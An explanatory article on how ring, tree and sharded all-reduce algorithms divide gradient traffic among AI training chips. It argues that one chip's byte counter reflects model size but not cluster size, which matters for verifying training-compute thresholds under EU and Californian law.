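# What one AI chip's all-reduce traffic shows about model size, and why it does not show cluster size

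## Training compute, data parallelism and the byte counter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments treat it as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be, and laws in Europe and the United States now attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount. Developers of large models divide the arithmetic among thousands of chips, which have to exchange data constantly. Each chip can keep a running total of the bytes it sends and receives. How the chips share the work determines what one chip's total reveals about the model and the training run.

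### Parameters, gradients and training steps

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. P is the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it.

Training is a long series of steps. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, they compute each parameter's gradient, which is how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. They then move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step begins with a new batch of text.

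Every parameter has one gradient, so a model's gradients take up a predictable amount of space. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, gives the gradient payload as P × s, where P is the number of parameters and s is the number of bytes per value. For 405 billion parameters, that is 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per value and 1,620 gigabytes at 4. The tutorial distinguishes this payload, which is the data the chips must combine, from the network traffic, which also depends on how the chips divide the work and which algorithm they use to combine the data.

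### Why replicas combine their gradients

No single chip could finish a large training run in a reasonable time, so developers use thousands of accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs that specialise in the arithmetic training requires. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists 2,048 chips for DeepSeek V3 and 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. xAI's cluster in Memphis had reached 100,000 chips by July 2024.

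The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. All replicas start a step with identical parameters, but they read different text and so compute different gradients. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 for a parameter whose value is 1.00. With a step size of 0.1, the first replica alone would move the parameter to 0.96, and the second would move it to 0.98. The replicas would then be slightly different models, and the difference would grow with every step. If they first average their gradients to 0.3, both move the parameter to 0.97 and stay identical.

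The averaging also gives the right answer, in a precise sense. When N replicas each process the same number of tokens, the mean of their gradients,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

equals the gradient that one enormous chip would have computed from the whole batch. Data parallelism of this kind therefore changes who does the arithmetic and leaves the result alone, apart from rounding.

An all-reduce produces the sum. Each chip starts with its own values and ends with the total over all chips. M is the payload, the number of bytes of gradients to combine in one all-reduce, and the N chips that take part form a synchronising group. In the usual versions, each chip sends a nearly fixed multiple of M regardless of N.

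A large model may not fit in one chip's memory. At 2 bytes per value, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B alone need 810 gigabytes, and a common version of Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. Developers therefore split each replica of such a model over several chips, which is called model parallelism. Each chip holds a portion of the model and combines gradients only for that portion, with the chips that hold the same portion in other replicas. The synchronising group can therefore be much smaller than G, the total number of chips working on the training run. G equals N only if the run uses data parallelism alone.

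### What a byte counter records

A byte counter is a running total, kept on or beside one chip, of the bytes that have passed over its links to other chips. The H100 already has something close to this, according to an analysis by the research organisation RAND cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips. Its built-in counters measure bandwidth over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, and PCIe, the general-purpose connection to the rest of the machine. Bandwidth is bytes per unit of time, so a complete log of it gives the total bytes. Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari judges them a weak defence against an owner who wants to falsify the reading.

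Even an accurate byte counter gives only the total sent, without separating the kinds of data in it. If the total rises by 1,620 gigabytes between two readings, the increase may consist of gradients, but it may also include parameters on their way to another chip, intermediate results that one part of a split model passes to the next, or a saved copy of the model bound for storage. The counter also doesn't record how many other chips there are.

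According to Ansari, the H100 also has a counter for floating-point operations. That counter covers only one chip's arithmetic, so it doesn't replace the byte counter. Training compute is the sum over every chip in the run, and someone with access to one chip still doesn't know how many chips there are.

### The legal thresholds

Legislators use total training compute to define which models they regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

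The EU amended the Act through a regulation dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25 and still lets the Commission change it by delegated act. Enforcement of the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026.

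California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for stricter rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory baseline standards, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. These are proposals, and the 10^26 definition still applies. New York has adopted the same figure in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report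 Disasters* (2026).

Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the Californian one. An error of a factor of three or four in that estimate would be enough to move the model across one of the thresholds. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. This lack of independent checks is why people are interested in what chips record and in proposals for metering and verification.

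### Two ways to calculate training compute

A developer can count the operations that the model requires or the operations that the hardware performs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, call these the architecture-based and hardware-based approaches in an annex on training compute. Providers may use any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30 percent, and they must document their assumptions.

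The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some large dense language models the annex reduces this to

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute and D is the number of tokens processed in the whole run. "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Erben and colleagues explain the 6. A forward pass costs about two operations per parameter for each token, in essence one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes four more. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

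The approximation leaves out some computation, chiefly the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. This matters little for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues compare the approximate result, 3.8 × 10^25, with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, and the two differ by about 6 percent. Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction because they send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, Erben and colleagues put only the active parameters into the formula, which may be a small fraction of the total.

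The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = G × L × H × U.

G is the number of chips (the Commission writes N), L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. Peak speed is listed on a data sheet, but utilisation is harder to find because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the typical range for language models, so an estimate that relies on a guess for U could be wrong by a factor of three even if every other value is known.

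The compute estimate multiplies the number of chips by the training time, so total chip-hours can replace both figures. In another of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, whether 1,000 chips ran for 370 hours or 10,000 chips ran for 37.

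The two formulas should give the same result, and Erben and colleagues recommend checking one against the other. For example, the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. Its 16,384 H100 chips have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilisation they would need 68 days. That fits the two to four months that the study reports for the largest runs.

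Neither formula specifies which operations count towards the legal total. For the 10^25 test, the Commission wants all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training text that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of that text. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Model evaluations do not count, nor do failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Erben and colleagues had leaned towards leaving synthetic data out, though they acknowledged that a recital of the Act mentions it. Chips that only generate text run forward passes and compute no gradients, so they add to the legal total without producing gradient traffic. They may still exchange many bytes, because a model split over several chips has to pass intermediate results between them even in a forward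 pass.

### Which of these numbers can one chip supply?

The first formula requires P and D, and the second requires G, L, H and U. A reader with access to one chip can look up H and measure U on that chip with its operation counter. A time-stamped log shows how long the chip was busy, which is a fair estimate of L if the other chips ran for the same time. The byte counter would have to supply P, D or G. P is the same in every replica, and in plain data parallelism each chip handles a gradient payload of P × s bytes at every step, so traffic on one chip might reflect P. D and G are totals over the whole run. The counter could reveal either one only if the number of bytes one chip sends changed when more chips joined the group.

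## Bytes sent per chip in ring and tree all-reduce

The number of bytes each chip sends in an all-reduce barely changes as more chips join the synchronising group, but this depends on the algorithm. If each of N chips sent its full gradients, M bytes, to every other chip, it would send M(N − 1) bytes per step. In a group of 1,024 chips, that is 1,023 times its payload, and anyone who knew M could work out the size of the group from a byte counter on one chip. If a central chip instead collected all the gradients, added them up and returned the total, the other chips would send only M bytes each, but the central one would send M(N − 1). *Enhancing the Performance Analysis of NCCL GPU Collectives* (Cerar, 2026) contrasts such central designs, whose communication load grows in proportion to the number of chips, with the ring, where the volume per chip approaches a constant.

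The better methods rely on a sum taking up no more space than one of its terms. Two 2-byte gradients add up to a value that also fits in 2 bytes. A chip that receives a neighbour's gradients can therefore add its own and pass on the result without sending more than it received.

### A ring of four chips

In *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, Patarasuk and Yuan (2009) described a ring algorithm for all-reduce. They took its parts from earlier work and added a proof that no method can perform all-reduce with less traffic.

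Take four chips, numbered 0 to 3. Chip 0 sends only to chip 1, chip 1 to chip 2, chip 2 to chip 3, and chip 3 back to chip 0. The ring is a rule about who sends to whom, and the cables may follow another layout. Each chip cuts its gradients into four equal pieces of M/4 bytes, also numbered 0 to 3. Piece 0 covers the same quarter of the parameters on every chip. The all-reduce then takes six rounds, and in each round every chip sends one piece to the next chip:

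| Round | Chip 0 sends | Chip 1 sends | Chip 2 sends | Chip 3 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | piece 3 | piece 0 | piece 1 | piece 2 |
| 2 | piece 2 | piece 3 | piece 0 | piece 1 |
| 3 | piece 1 | piece 2 | piece 3 | piece 0 |
| 4 | piece 0 | piece 1 | piece 2 | piece 3 |
| 5 | piece 3 | piece 0 | piece 1 | piece 2 |
| 6 | piece 2 | piece 3 | piece 0 | piece 1 |

For example, one parameter in piece 0 might have a gradient of 0.4 on chip 0, 0.2 on chip 1, 0.1 on chip 2 and 0.3 on chip 3. In round 1, chip 1 sends 0.2 to chip 2, which adds its own 0.1 to get 0.3. In round 2, chip 2 sends 0.3 to chip 3, which adds its own 0.3 to get 0.6. In round 3, chip 3 sends 0.6 to chip 0, which adds its own 0.4 to get the complete sum, 1.0. The other three pieces travel around the ring in the same way at the same time, each starting from a different chip. After three rounds, every chip holds one fully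 summed piece, which completes the reduce-scatter.

In the other three rounds, the all-gather, the chips pass along finished pieces without adding anything. Chip 0 sends the finished 1.0 to chip 1. Chip 1 keeps a copy and sends it to chip 2, which keeps a copy and sends it to chip 3. At the end, all four chips have all four finished pieces. Dividing 1.0 by four gives the mean gradient, 0.25.

Each chip has sent six pieces of size M/4, or 1.5M in total. It has also received 1.5M, so a counter that adds both directions would show 3M. The figures below are for outgoing bytes only.

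Nvidia's chips follow this schedule in practice. PyTorch and other AI frameworks use the Nvidia Collective Communication Library (NCCL) to move data between chips. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows from the library's source code that a ring all-reduce among k chips has 2k − 1 steps. Each chip only sends in the first step and only receives in the last, so it sends 2k − 2 times, which is six times for k = 4. NCCL also divides the gradients among several parallel channels, but this does not change the total number of bytes sent.

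### From four chips to sixteen thousand

With N chips there are N pieces of M/N bytes. The reduce-scatter takes N − 1 rounds and the all-gather another N − 1, and a chip sends one piece in each round:

bytes sent per chip = 2(N − 1) × M/N = 2M(N − 1)/N.

If the group doubles in size, there are about twice as many rounds, but each piece is half as large, so each chip sends almost the same number of bytes in total.

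The total over all chips is N times the amount for one chip:

bytes sent by all chips = N × 2M(N − 1)/N = 2M(N − 1).

This total grows with the number of chips in the group. The table shows the results of both formulas for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient, so M is 16 gigabytes.

| Chips in the group (N) | Multiple of M sent per chip | Sent by one chip | Sent by all chips |
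|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| 8 | 1.75 | 28 GB | 224 GB |
| 64 | 1.969 | 31.5 GB | 2,016 GB |
| 1,024 | 1.998 | 31.97 GB | 32,736 GB |
| 16,384 | 1.9999 | 31.998 GB | 524,256 GB |

When the group grows sixteenfold, from 1,024 to 16,384 chips, one chip's traffic rises by about 29 megabytes in 32 gigabytes, or less than 0.1 percent. That difference is too small to determine N unless M is known almost exactly. Total traffic rises from about 33 terabytes to 524, but the added chips' counters record almost all of the increase.

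The formula is linear in M, so the bytes sent in a step add up to the same total whether the training software combines all the gradients in one all-reduce or splits them into many smaller ones. Rounding is a minor exception. As Patarasuk and Yuan note, when the number of values doesn't divide evenly by N, the pieces round up to a whole number of values, and the excess can be considerable for a small payload on a large group. For 8 billion values on 16,384 chips, rounding up adds less than two parts in a million.

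Benchmark software uses the same multiple. AWS's *NCCOM-TEST User Guide* describes a test for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, that measures how long an all-reduce takes, divides the payload by that time, and multiplies the result by 2(N − 1)/N to get the speed at which each chip sends data. In the guide's sample output for two chips, the speeds before and after the multiplication are both 40.69 gigabytes per second, because the multiple is 1 when N = 2. Nvidia's equivalent test uses the same factor, according to code quoted in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Both tests use the formula to calculate speed and don't count the bytes sent, so they are evidence that engineers at both companies treat the formula as standard, but they don't independently confirm it.

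### Two other methods with the same result

A ring isn't the only arrangement that gives 2M(N − 1)/N. When Patarasuk and Yuan wrote, the most widely used method was a "butterfly", in which chips exchange data in changing pairs. With eight chips, each sends half of its payload to a first partner, a quarter to a second and an eighth to a third. After every exchange it adds up the part it has kept. That comes to

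M/2 + M/4 + M/8 = 7M/8,

and the chips then run the exchanges in reverse to share the finished pieces, which costs another 7M/8. The total is 1.75M, exactly as in a ring of eight, after 6 rounds instead of 14. The drawback is that the changing pairs compete for the same network links. On a cluster with 128 processors, Patarasuk and Yuan found their ring faster than the butterfly for payloads above 256 kilobytes.

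The hierarchical ring treats chips in the same server differently from chips in other servers. Nvidia's *Massively Scale Your Deep Learning Training with NCCL 2.4* describes the sequence: a reduce-scatter inside each server, all-reduces between servers, and an all-gather inside each server. Take 128 servers with 8 chips each, for a group of 1,024. The reduce-scatter costs each chip 7M/8, or 0.875M, and leaves it with one eighth of the payload. It combines that eighth with the matching chips in the 127 other servers, which costs

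2 × (M/8) × (127/128) ≈ 0.248M.

In the final all-gather, each chip sends another 0.875M. The total is 1.998M, the same as for one ring of 1,024 chips. The two totals are equal for any number of servers and any number of chips per server.

### The least that any method can send

Patarasuk and Yuan's lower bound explains the agreement. They count the transfers needed to sum a single value, such as the gradient of one parameter, across N chips. A transfer is one message in which a chip sends its own value or a partial sum. Any algorithm needs at least 2(N − 1) transfers for every chip to finish with the total.

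Simple counting shows only that at least N transfers are needed. Every chip has to send at least once, so that its value reaches the others, and every chip has to receive at least once, but each transfer is a send for one chip and a receipt for another. Patarasuk and Yuan prove the stronger bound by induction. They prove it for two chips, then show that each additional chip needs at least two more transfers.

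With two chips, only the recipient can have both values after one message, so they need two messages, which matches 2(N − 1) for N = 2.

Now suppose the bound holds for N chips, and take any method that works for N + 1. Let Z be the chip that receives the last message. The other N chips receive nothing after that point, so they must already have what they need to compute the total, and we can delete the last message without affecting them.

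The next step is to remove Z's own value from every remaining message and every partial sum. The other N chips still end up with the total of their own N values, and the proof can now delete a second message. There are two possibilities:

- Some message contained nothing except Z's value. It is now empty and can go.
- There was no such message. Z must still have sent something, because the others needed its value. Let Y be the first chip that Z sent a message to, and let Y take over Z's part: it receives what Z would have received and sends what Z would have sent. Z's first message to Y is now a message from Y to itself, so it can go too.

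In the first case, Z may still relay data for the others, but the bound still holds because it also covers methods that route data through additional chips. Either way, N chips have completed an all-reduce with at least two fewer messages than the N + 1 chips used. An all-reduce among N chips needs at least 2(N − 1) messages, so the larger group needed at least 2N, which is the bound for N + 1 chips.

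The central method from the start of this section reaches the minimum exactly, because N − 1 chips send their values to the centre and the centre sends back N − 1 copies of the total. The bound therefore cannot be raised.

Patarasuk and Yuan extend the minimum from one value to a whole payload by assuming that the chips do not compress the data and that the values are independent, so a chip cannot work out one gradient from another. Under these assumptions, every value needs its own 2(N − 1) transfers, and the chips together must send at least 2M(N − 1) bytes. If M is calculated from the full gradients, training software can go below that figure by rounding gradients to fewer bits before sending them or by leaving out the small ones.

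The bound applies to the total, so chips must send at least 2M(N − 1)/N on average, but an individual chip can send less. Its only floor is M, because each of its gradients has to leave it at least once, alone or as part of a sum. In the central method with 1,024 chips, 1,023 of them send only M each, while the centre sends 1,023M. The total is 2,046M and the average is 1.998M, the same as in a ring. The ring, however, divides this minimum total equally among the chips. The equal division helps someone who reads a byte counter on one chip, and they would lose that benefit if the software used another method.

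### Trees

The ring's weakness is delay. In a ring of 16,384 chips, an all-reduce takes 32,766 rounds. Hu and colleagues put the delay of NCCL's protocol for large messages at about 6 microseconds per hop, so the rounds would add about 0.2 seconds. That is tolerable for a large payload, because a chip needs about 1.3 seconds to send 32 gigabytes at 25 gigabytes per second, the network speed in their tests. For a payload of 10 megabytes, however, the transfer takes less than a millisecond, so nearly all of the time would be delay.

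A tree has far fewer hops than a ring. In a binary tree, one chip is the root, and every chip has at most two children. Chips without children are leaves. A binary tree of 16,384 chips is about 14 levels deep, so data can travel from the lowest leaf to the root and back in about 28 hops.

The all-reduce has two phases. In the first phase, the leaves send their gradients to their parents. Each middle chip adds its own gradients to those it receives from its children and sends the sum to its parent, until the root has the total. In the second phase, the root sends the total to its children, and each middle chip passes it on to its own children.

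Every link between a parent and a child carries M upwards in the first phase and M downwards in the second. A chip therefore sends M for each link it has:

- A leaf has one link, to its parent, and sends M.
- A middle chip with two children has three links and sends 3M.
- A root with two children has two links and sends 2M.

A tree of seven chips has four leaves, two middle chips and a root. The leaves send 4M in total, the middle chips 6M and the root 2M, which adds up to 12M. The general formula, 2M(N − 1), also gives 12M. The formula holds for any tree because connecting N chips takes N − 1 links, each of which carries 2M. A tree therefore sends the same minimum total as a ring, but divides it unequally among the chips.

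In a tree all-reduce, the number of bytes a chip sends depends on its position in the tree, not on N. A leaf sends M bytes whether the tree has seven chips or seven thousand, while two chips in the same group may differ by a factor of three.

This depends on the limit of two children per chip. In a binomial tree, another common design, the number of children at the root grows with the logarithm of N. With 1,024 chips the root has ten children and sends 10M, and with 16,384 it has fourteen and sends 14M. Patarasuk and Yuan tested a scheme with binomial trees on 128 processors and found that it did poorly with large payloads, which they attribute to one process having to handle this growing volume.

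### Double binary trees

In a plain binary tree, the leaves send a third as much as the middle chips, so much of their capacity goes unused. Nvidia addressed this in version 2.4 of NCCL, using a method based on an algorithm published in 2009. Because at least half the chips in a binary tree are leaves, NCCL can build a second tree over the same chips in which the first tree's leaves become middle chips and its middle chips become leaves. According to Hu and colleagues, the second tree is a mirror image of the first when the number of members is even, and the first tree shifted by one position when it is odd.

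Each tree carries half the payload. A chip that is a leaf in one tree and a middle chip with two children in the other sends

M/2 + 3M/2 = 2M.

Nvidia describes the same result by laying one tree over the other. Almost every chip then has two parents and two children, and it sends half the payload to each of the four. The roots are exceptions. Each has one child in the tree where it is the root and one parent in the tree where it is a leaf, so it sends M/2 twice, or M. If there are two such roots and the other N − 2 chips send 2M each, the total is

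2M(N − 2) + 2M = 2M(N − 1),

which is again the minimum.

For eight chips, the total is the same under all of these methods, and only its division among the chips differs:

| Method, with eight chips | Bytes sent by each chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ring or butterfly | 1.75M from all eight | 14M |
| Central chip | M from seven, 7M from the centre | 14M |
| Chain | M from the two ends, 2M from the other six | 14M |
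| Single binary tree, root with one child | M from the root and four leaves, 3M from three middle chips | 14M |
| Double binary tree | M from the two roots, 2M from the other six | 14M |

A chain is a tree in which every chip except the last has one child. NCCL uses chains inside servers.

### Which algorithm NCCL uses

NCCL chooses an algorithm each time the training software calls an all-reduce. According to Hu and colleagues, it estimates which option will be fastest from the payload size, the chip type and how the chips are connected. The operator can override this choice with the NCCL_ALGO setting. In tests on 16 servers with Nvidia's GH200 chips, Hu and colleagues found the ring best for large payloads and the tree best for small ones.

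The number of chips also affects the choice between rings and trees. Nvidia ran NCCL on up to 24,576 chips of the Summit supercomputer and found that trees cut the delay by a factor of up to 180 compared with rings. *Summit NCCL* (2019), Oak Ridge National Laboratory's slides on those tests, lists the ring at 100 percent of the available bandwidth and the double tree at 95 percent. The delay grows in proportion to N for the ring but only with the logarithm of N for the tree. NCCL switches back to rings whenever they give more bandwidth, so it may use both in one training run, for payloads of different sizes.

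The Summit tests also offer some indirect support for the constant multiple. Nvidia reports that double trees kept their full bandwidth as the group grew, apart from a slight loss when traffic crossed the third tier of network switches. If each chip had needed to send many more bytes in a larger group, large payloads would have taken correspondingly longer.

NCCL's trees branch only between servers. Hu and colleagues explain that the library links the chips inside a server in a chain. Chips in the same server can therefore send different amounts. For example, an eight-chip server might be a leaf in one tree and have two child servers in the other, with the chip at the head of its chain holding all the connections to other servers. In the first tree that chip has two links, one to the parent server and one to its neighbour in the chain. In the second it has four. It sends M/2 over each link,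 or 3M in total. The chip at the far end of the chain sends M and the six between them send 2M each, which makes 16M for the server, or 2M per chip on average. In practice the differences between chips may be smaller, because NCCL's parallel channels can leave a server through different network cards and so need not all use the same chip as the head.

If the network switches do the summing, each chip can send its gradients to the switch once and get the total back, which can reduce the bytes it sends to about M. Cerar lists six all-reduce algorithms in NCCL 2.29.2: the ring, the tree, and four that rely on such switches.

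### A measurement on eight GPUs

*SNOOPIE* (Issa, Sasongko and colleagues, 2024) recorded the traffic of individual chips during an all-reduce. Its tool, Snoopie, inserts a small routine into programs running on Nvidia chips. The routine logs each read from or write to another chip's memory, and the tool identifies the two chips involved. Unlike the benchmarks from AWS and Nvidia, Snoopie tracks the data that chips actually move. It slows programs down by a factor of between 2 and 96.

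Issa and colleagues ran NCCL's all-reduce test on one server with eight A100 chips, once with the ring and once with the tree. With the ring, all eight chips exchanged almost the same volume of data. With the tree, the transfers formed a chain from GPU 0 to GPU 7, as they should inside a single server. GPUs 0 and 7 each exchanged less data than each of the six chips between them. The researchers had expected this because a chip at the end of the chain sends the payload once, while the others send it twice.

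The result matches the table for eight chips, in which every chip in a ring sends 1.75M, while those in a chain send M at the ends and 2M in between. Issa and colleagues present it as a diagram of relative volumes, so it confirms which chips send more but is a weaker test of the exact multiples. It also can't test what happens as N grows, because it covers a single server and the tool could not yet follow traffic between servers. For large groups, the evidence is still the derivation and, less directly, Nvidia's results from Summit.

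The same researchers also used Snoopie on a training run of CosmoFlow, a model that estimates properties of the universe from maps of matter. With data parallelism in PyTorch, the traffic again formed a balanced chain across the eight chips.

Changing the algorithm can change a chip's byte count as much as changing the number of chips. On this server, each GPU sends 1.75M with the ring. If NCCL switches to the tree, GPU 0's traffic falls by 43 percent to M, and the traffic of GPU 3, in the middle of the chain, rises by 14 percent to 2M. Growing the ring from 8 chips to 1,024 would also raise each chip's traffic by about 14 percent, from 1.75M to 1.998M.

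## Bytes sent per chip when the model is sharded

In plain data parallelism, every chip in the synchronising group stores the same parameters and optimizer state. Sharding removes this duplication by having each chip store only a piece of the model's state and fetch the rest from other chips when needed. With full sharding, each chip sends 1.5 times as many bytes as in an ordinary all-reduce, but the number of chips still has almost no effect on how many bytes each one sends.

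### What the chips split

In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the memory each parameter takes up during training. They assumed mixed precision, in which chips do most of the arithmetic with 2-byte numbers but update the model with 4-byte numbers. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. Adam, a popular method for calculating the updates, needs another 12 bytes, called the optimiser state: a 4-byte copy of the parameter, a 4-byte running average of its gradients and a 4-byte measure of how much they vary. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold.

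ZeRO divides this data among the chips in three cumulative stages. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the memory each chip needs when 64 chips train the 7.5-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | What the chips split | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 120 GB |
| 1 | Optimiser state | 31.4 GB |
| 2 | Optimiser state and gradients | 16.6 GB |
| 3 | Optimiser state, gradients and parameters | 1.9 GB |

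The figures leave out the intermediate results of the forward pass, which also take up memory.

### Stages 1 and 2

Suppose four chips train a model with P parameters, divided into four quarters. In stage 1, every chip has all the parameters, but chip 0 has the optimiser state only for quarter 0, chip 1 only for quarter 1, and so on. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own data and ends up with P gradients.
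2. A reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each chip with the sums for its own quarter.
3. Each chip updates its own quarter of the parameters.
4. An all-gather gives every chip all four updated quarters.

In an ordinary all-reduce, the all-gather distributes the summed gradients, and every chip then calculates the same update. In stage 1 the chips make the update between the two operations, so the all-gather distributes new parameters instead. There are as many parameters as gradients, so the number of values stays the same. In a ring of N chips, each operation costs a chip P(N − 1)/N values:

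values sent per chip = 2P(N − 1)/N.

Rajbhandari and colleagues round this to 2P.

Stage 2 uses the same two operations but starts the reduce-scatter earlier. As soon as the backward pass has produced the gradients for part of the model, the chips add them up, and each chip keeps only the sums it needs for its own update. This saves memory, and the traffic volume is still 2P.

### Stage 3

In stage 3 each chip permanently stores only its own quarter of the parameters, so it can't run the model without the others. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *ZeRO++*, set out the step as an algorithm:

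1. An all-gather gives every chip the full parameters. The chips run the forward pass and discard the parameters that belong to others.
2. A second all-gather fetches the same parameters again. The chips run the backward pass and discard them again.
3. A reduce-scatter leaves each chip with the summed gradients for its own quarter.
4. Each chip updates its own quarter.

The step doesn't need a final all-gather, because the next forward pass begins with one. In practice the chips gather the parameters a few layers at a time, so no chip has to hold the whole model at once.

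Two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter add up to

values sent per chip = 3P(N − 1)/N,

or about 3P for a large group. The extra P comes from discarding the parameters after the forward pass and fetching them again. Avesani and colleagues still used the resulting factor of 1.5 in 2026.

For the model with 8 billion parameters from the previous section, at 2 bytes per value, a chip in stage 1 or 2 sends as much as in the ring all-reduce there. In stage 3 it sends half as much again:

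| Chips in the group (N) | Sent by one chip, stage 3 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 42 GB |
| 64 | 47.25 GB |
| 1,024 | 47.95 GB |
| 16,384 | 47.997 GB |

N again appears only in the factor (N − 1)/N. Between 1,024 and 16,384 chips, stage 3 traffic per chip rises by 44 megabytes, which is less than 0.1 percent of the 48-gigabyte total. Each chip needs less memory as N grows, but a byte counter doesn't measure memory use.

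### Fully sharded training in PyTorch

Many developers shard their models with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which is part of PyTorch. FSDP divides the model into units of one or more layers, gathers the parameters of one unit at a time, and frees them after use (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023). With full sharding it follows the stage 3 pattern, and *PyTorch FSDP* also puts its traffic at 1.5 times that of an ordinary all-reduce.

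Two details change the total slightly. FSDP pads each unit so that it divides evenly among the N chips, which adds at most N − 1 values per unit. For 32 units on 16,384 chips, the padding is at most about half a million values, negligible next to 8 billion. FSDP also keeps the outermost unit in memory after the forward pass, so it gathers those parameters only once.

PyTorch's *FullyShardedDataParallel* (2022), the reference page for FSDP, describes an alternative to full sharding called SHARD_GRAD_OP, which keeps the gathered parameters in memory until the backward pass ends. This setting needs one all-gather and one reduce-scatter, so the volume falls back to 2P. FSDP2, the newer version, offers the same choice through reshard_after_forward.

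*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) presents a version of fully sharded training for Huawei's Ascend processors. In a test on 16 dies (a die is a single piece of silicon, and one processor may contain several), it ran 1,087 all-gathers and 531 reduce-scatters per step. That ratio of about two to one fits the stage 3 pattern, but the counts don't measure bytes, since individual operations can differ in size.

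### From values to bytes

If all three operations of stage 3 use 2-byte values, a chip in a large group sends 6 bytes per parameter in each step. Some developers add up gradients at 4 bytes to limit rounding errors, and FSDP has a separate setting for this. The chip then sends 2 bytes per parameter in each of the two all-gathers and 4 in the reduce-scatter, for a total of 8. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, sharded over one large group, each chip sends 2,430 gigabytes per step in the first case and 3,240 in the second.

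Stages 1 and 2 send 4 bytes per parameter with 2-byte gradients and 6 bytes with 4-byte gradients. A total of 6 bytes per parameter could therefore come from either stage 2 or stage 3, which makes it harder to infer the model's size from the traffic.

Compression can reduce the bytes further. ZeRO++, the system that Wang and colleagues built, sends parameters at 1 byte each in the forward pass and gradients at half a byte. It also keeps an additional copy of the parameters in each server, so that the second all-gather never leaves the server. If M is the size of the model at 2 bytes per parameter, the traffic between servers falls from 3M to

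0.5M + 0 + 0.25M = 0.75M.

The second all-gather still takes place inside each server, where a counter on the chip-to-chip links would record it.

In *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025) went further by splitting the parameters between just the two dies of one GPU on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips. In their model of the traffic, the forward and backward all-gathers always involve two dies, so their volume doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. Only the operations that combine gradients between servers and distribute the updated parameters involve the rest of the cluster. Xu and colleagues tested the design on up to 384 dies but measured its speed, not the bytes sent.

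### Several micro-batches per update

So far each chip has run one forward and one backward pass per step. If its share of the batch doesn't fit in memory, it can use gradient accumulation, which means processing the share in several micro-batches, adding up their gradients and updating the parameters once at the end. With plain data parallelism, the chips can run a single all-reduce after the last micro-batch.

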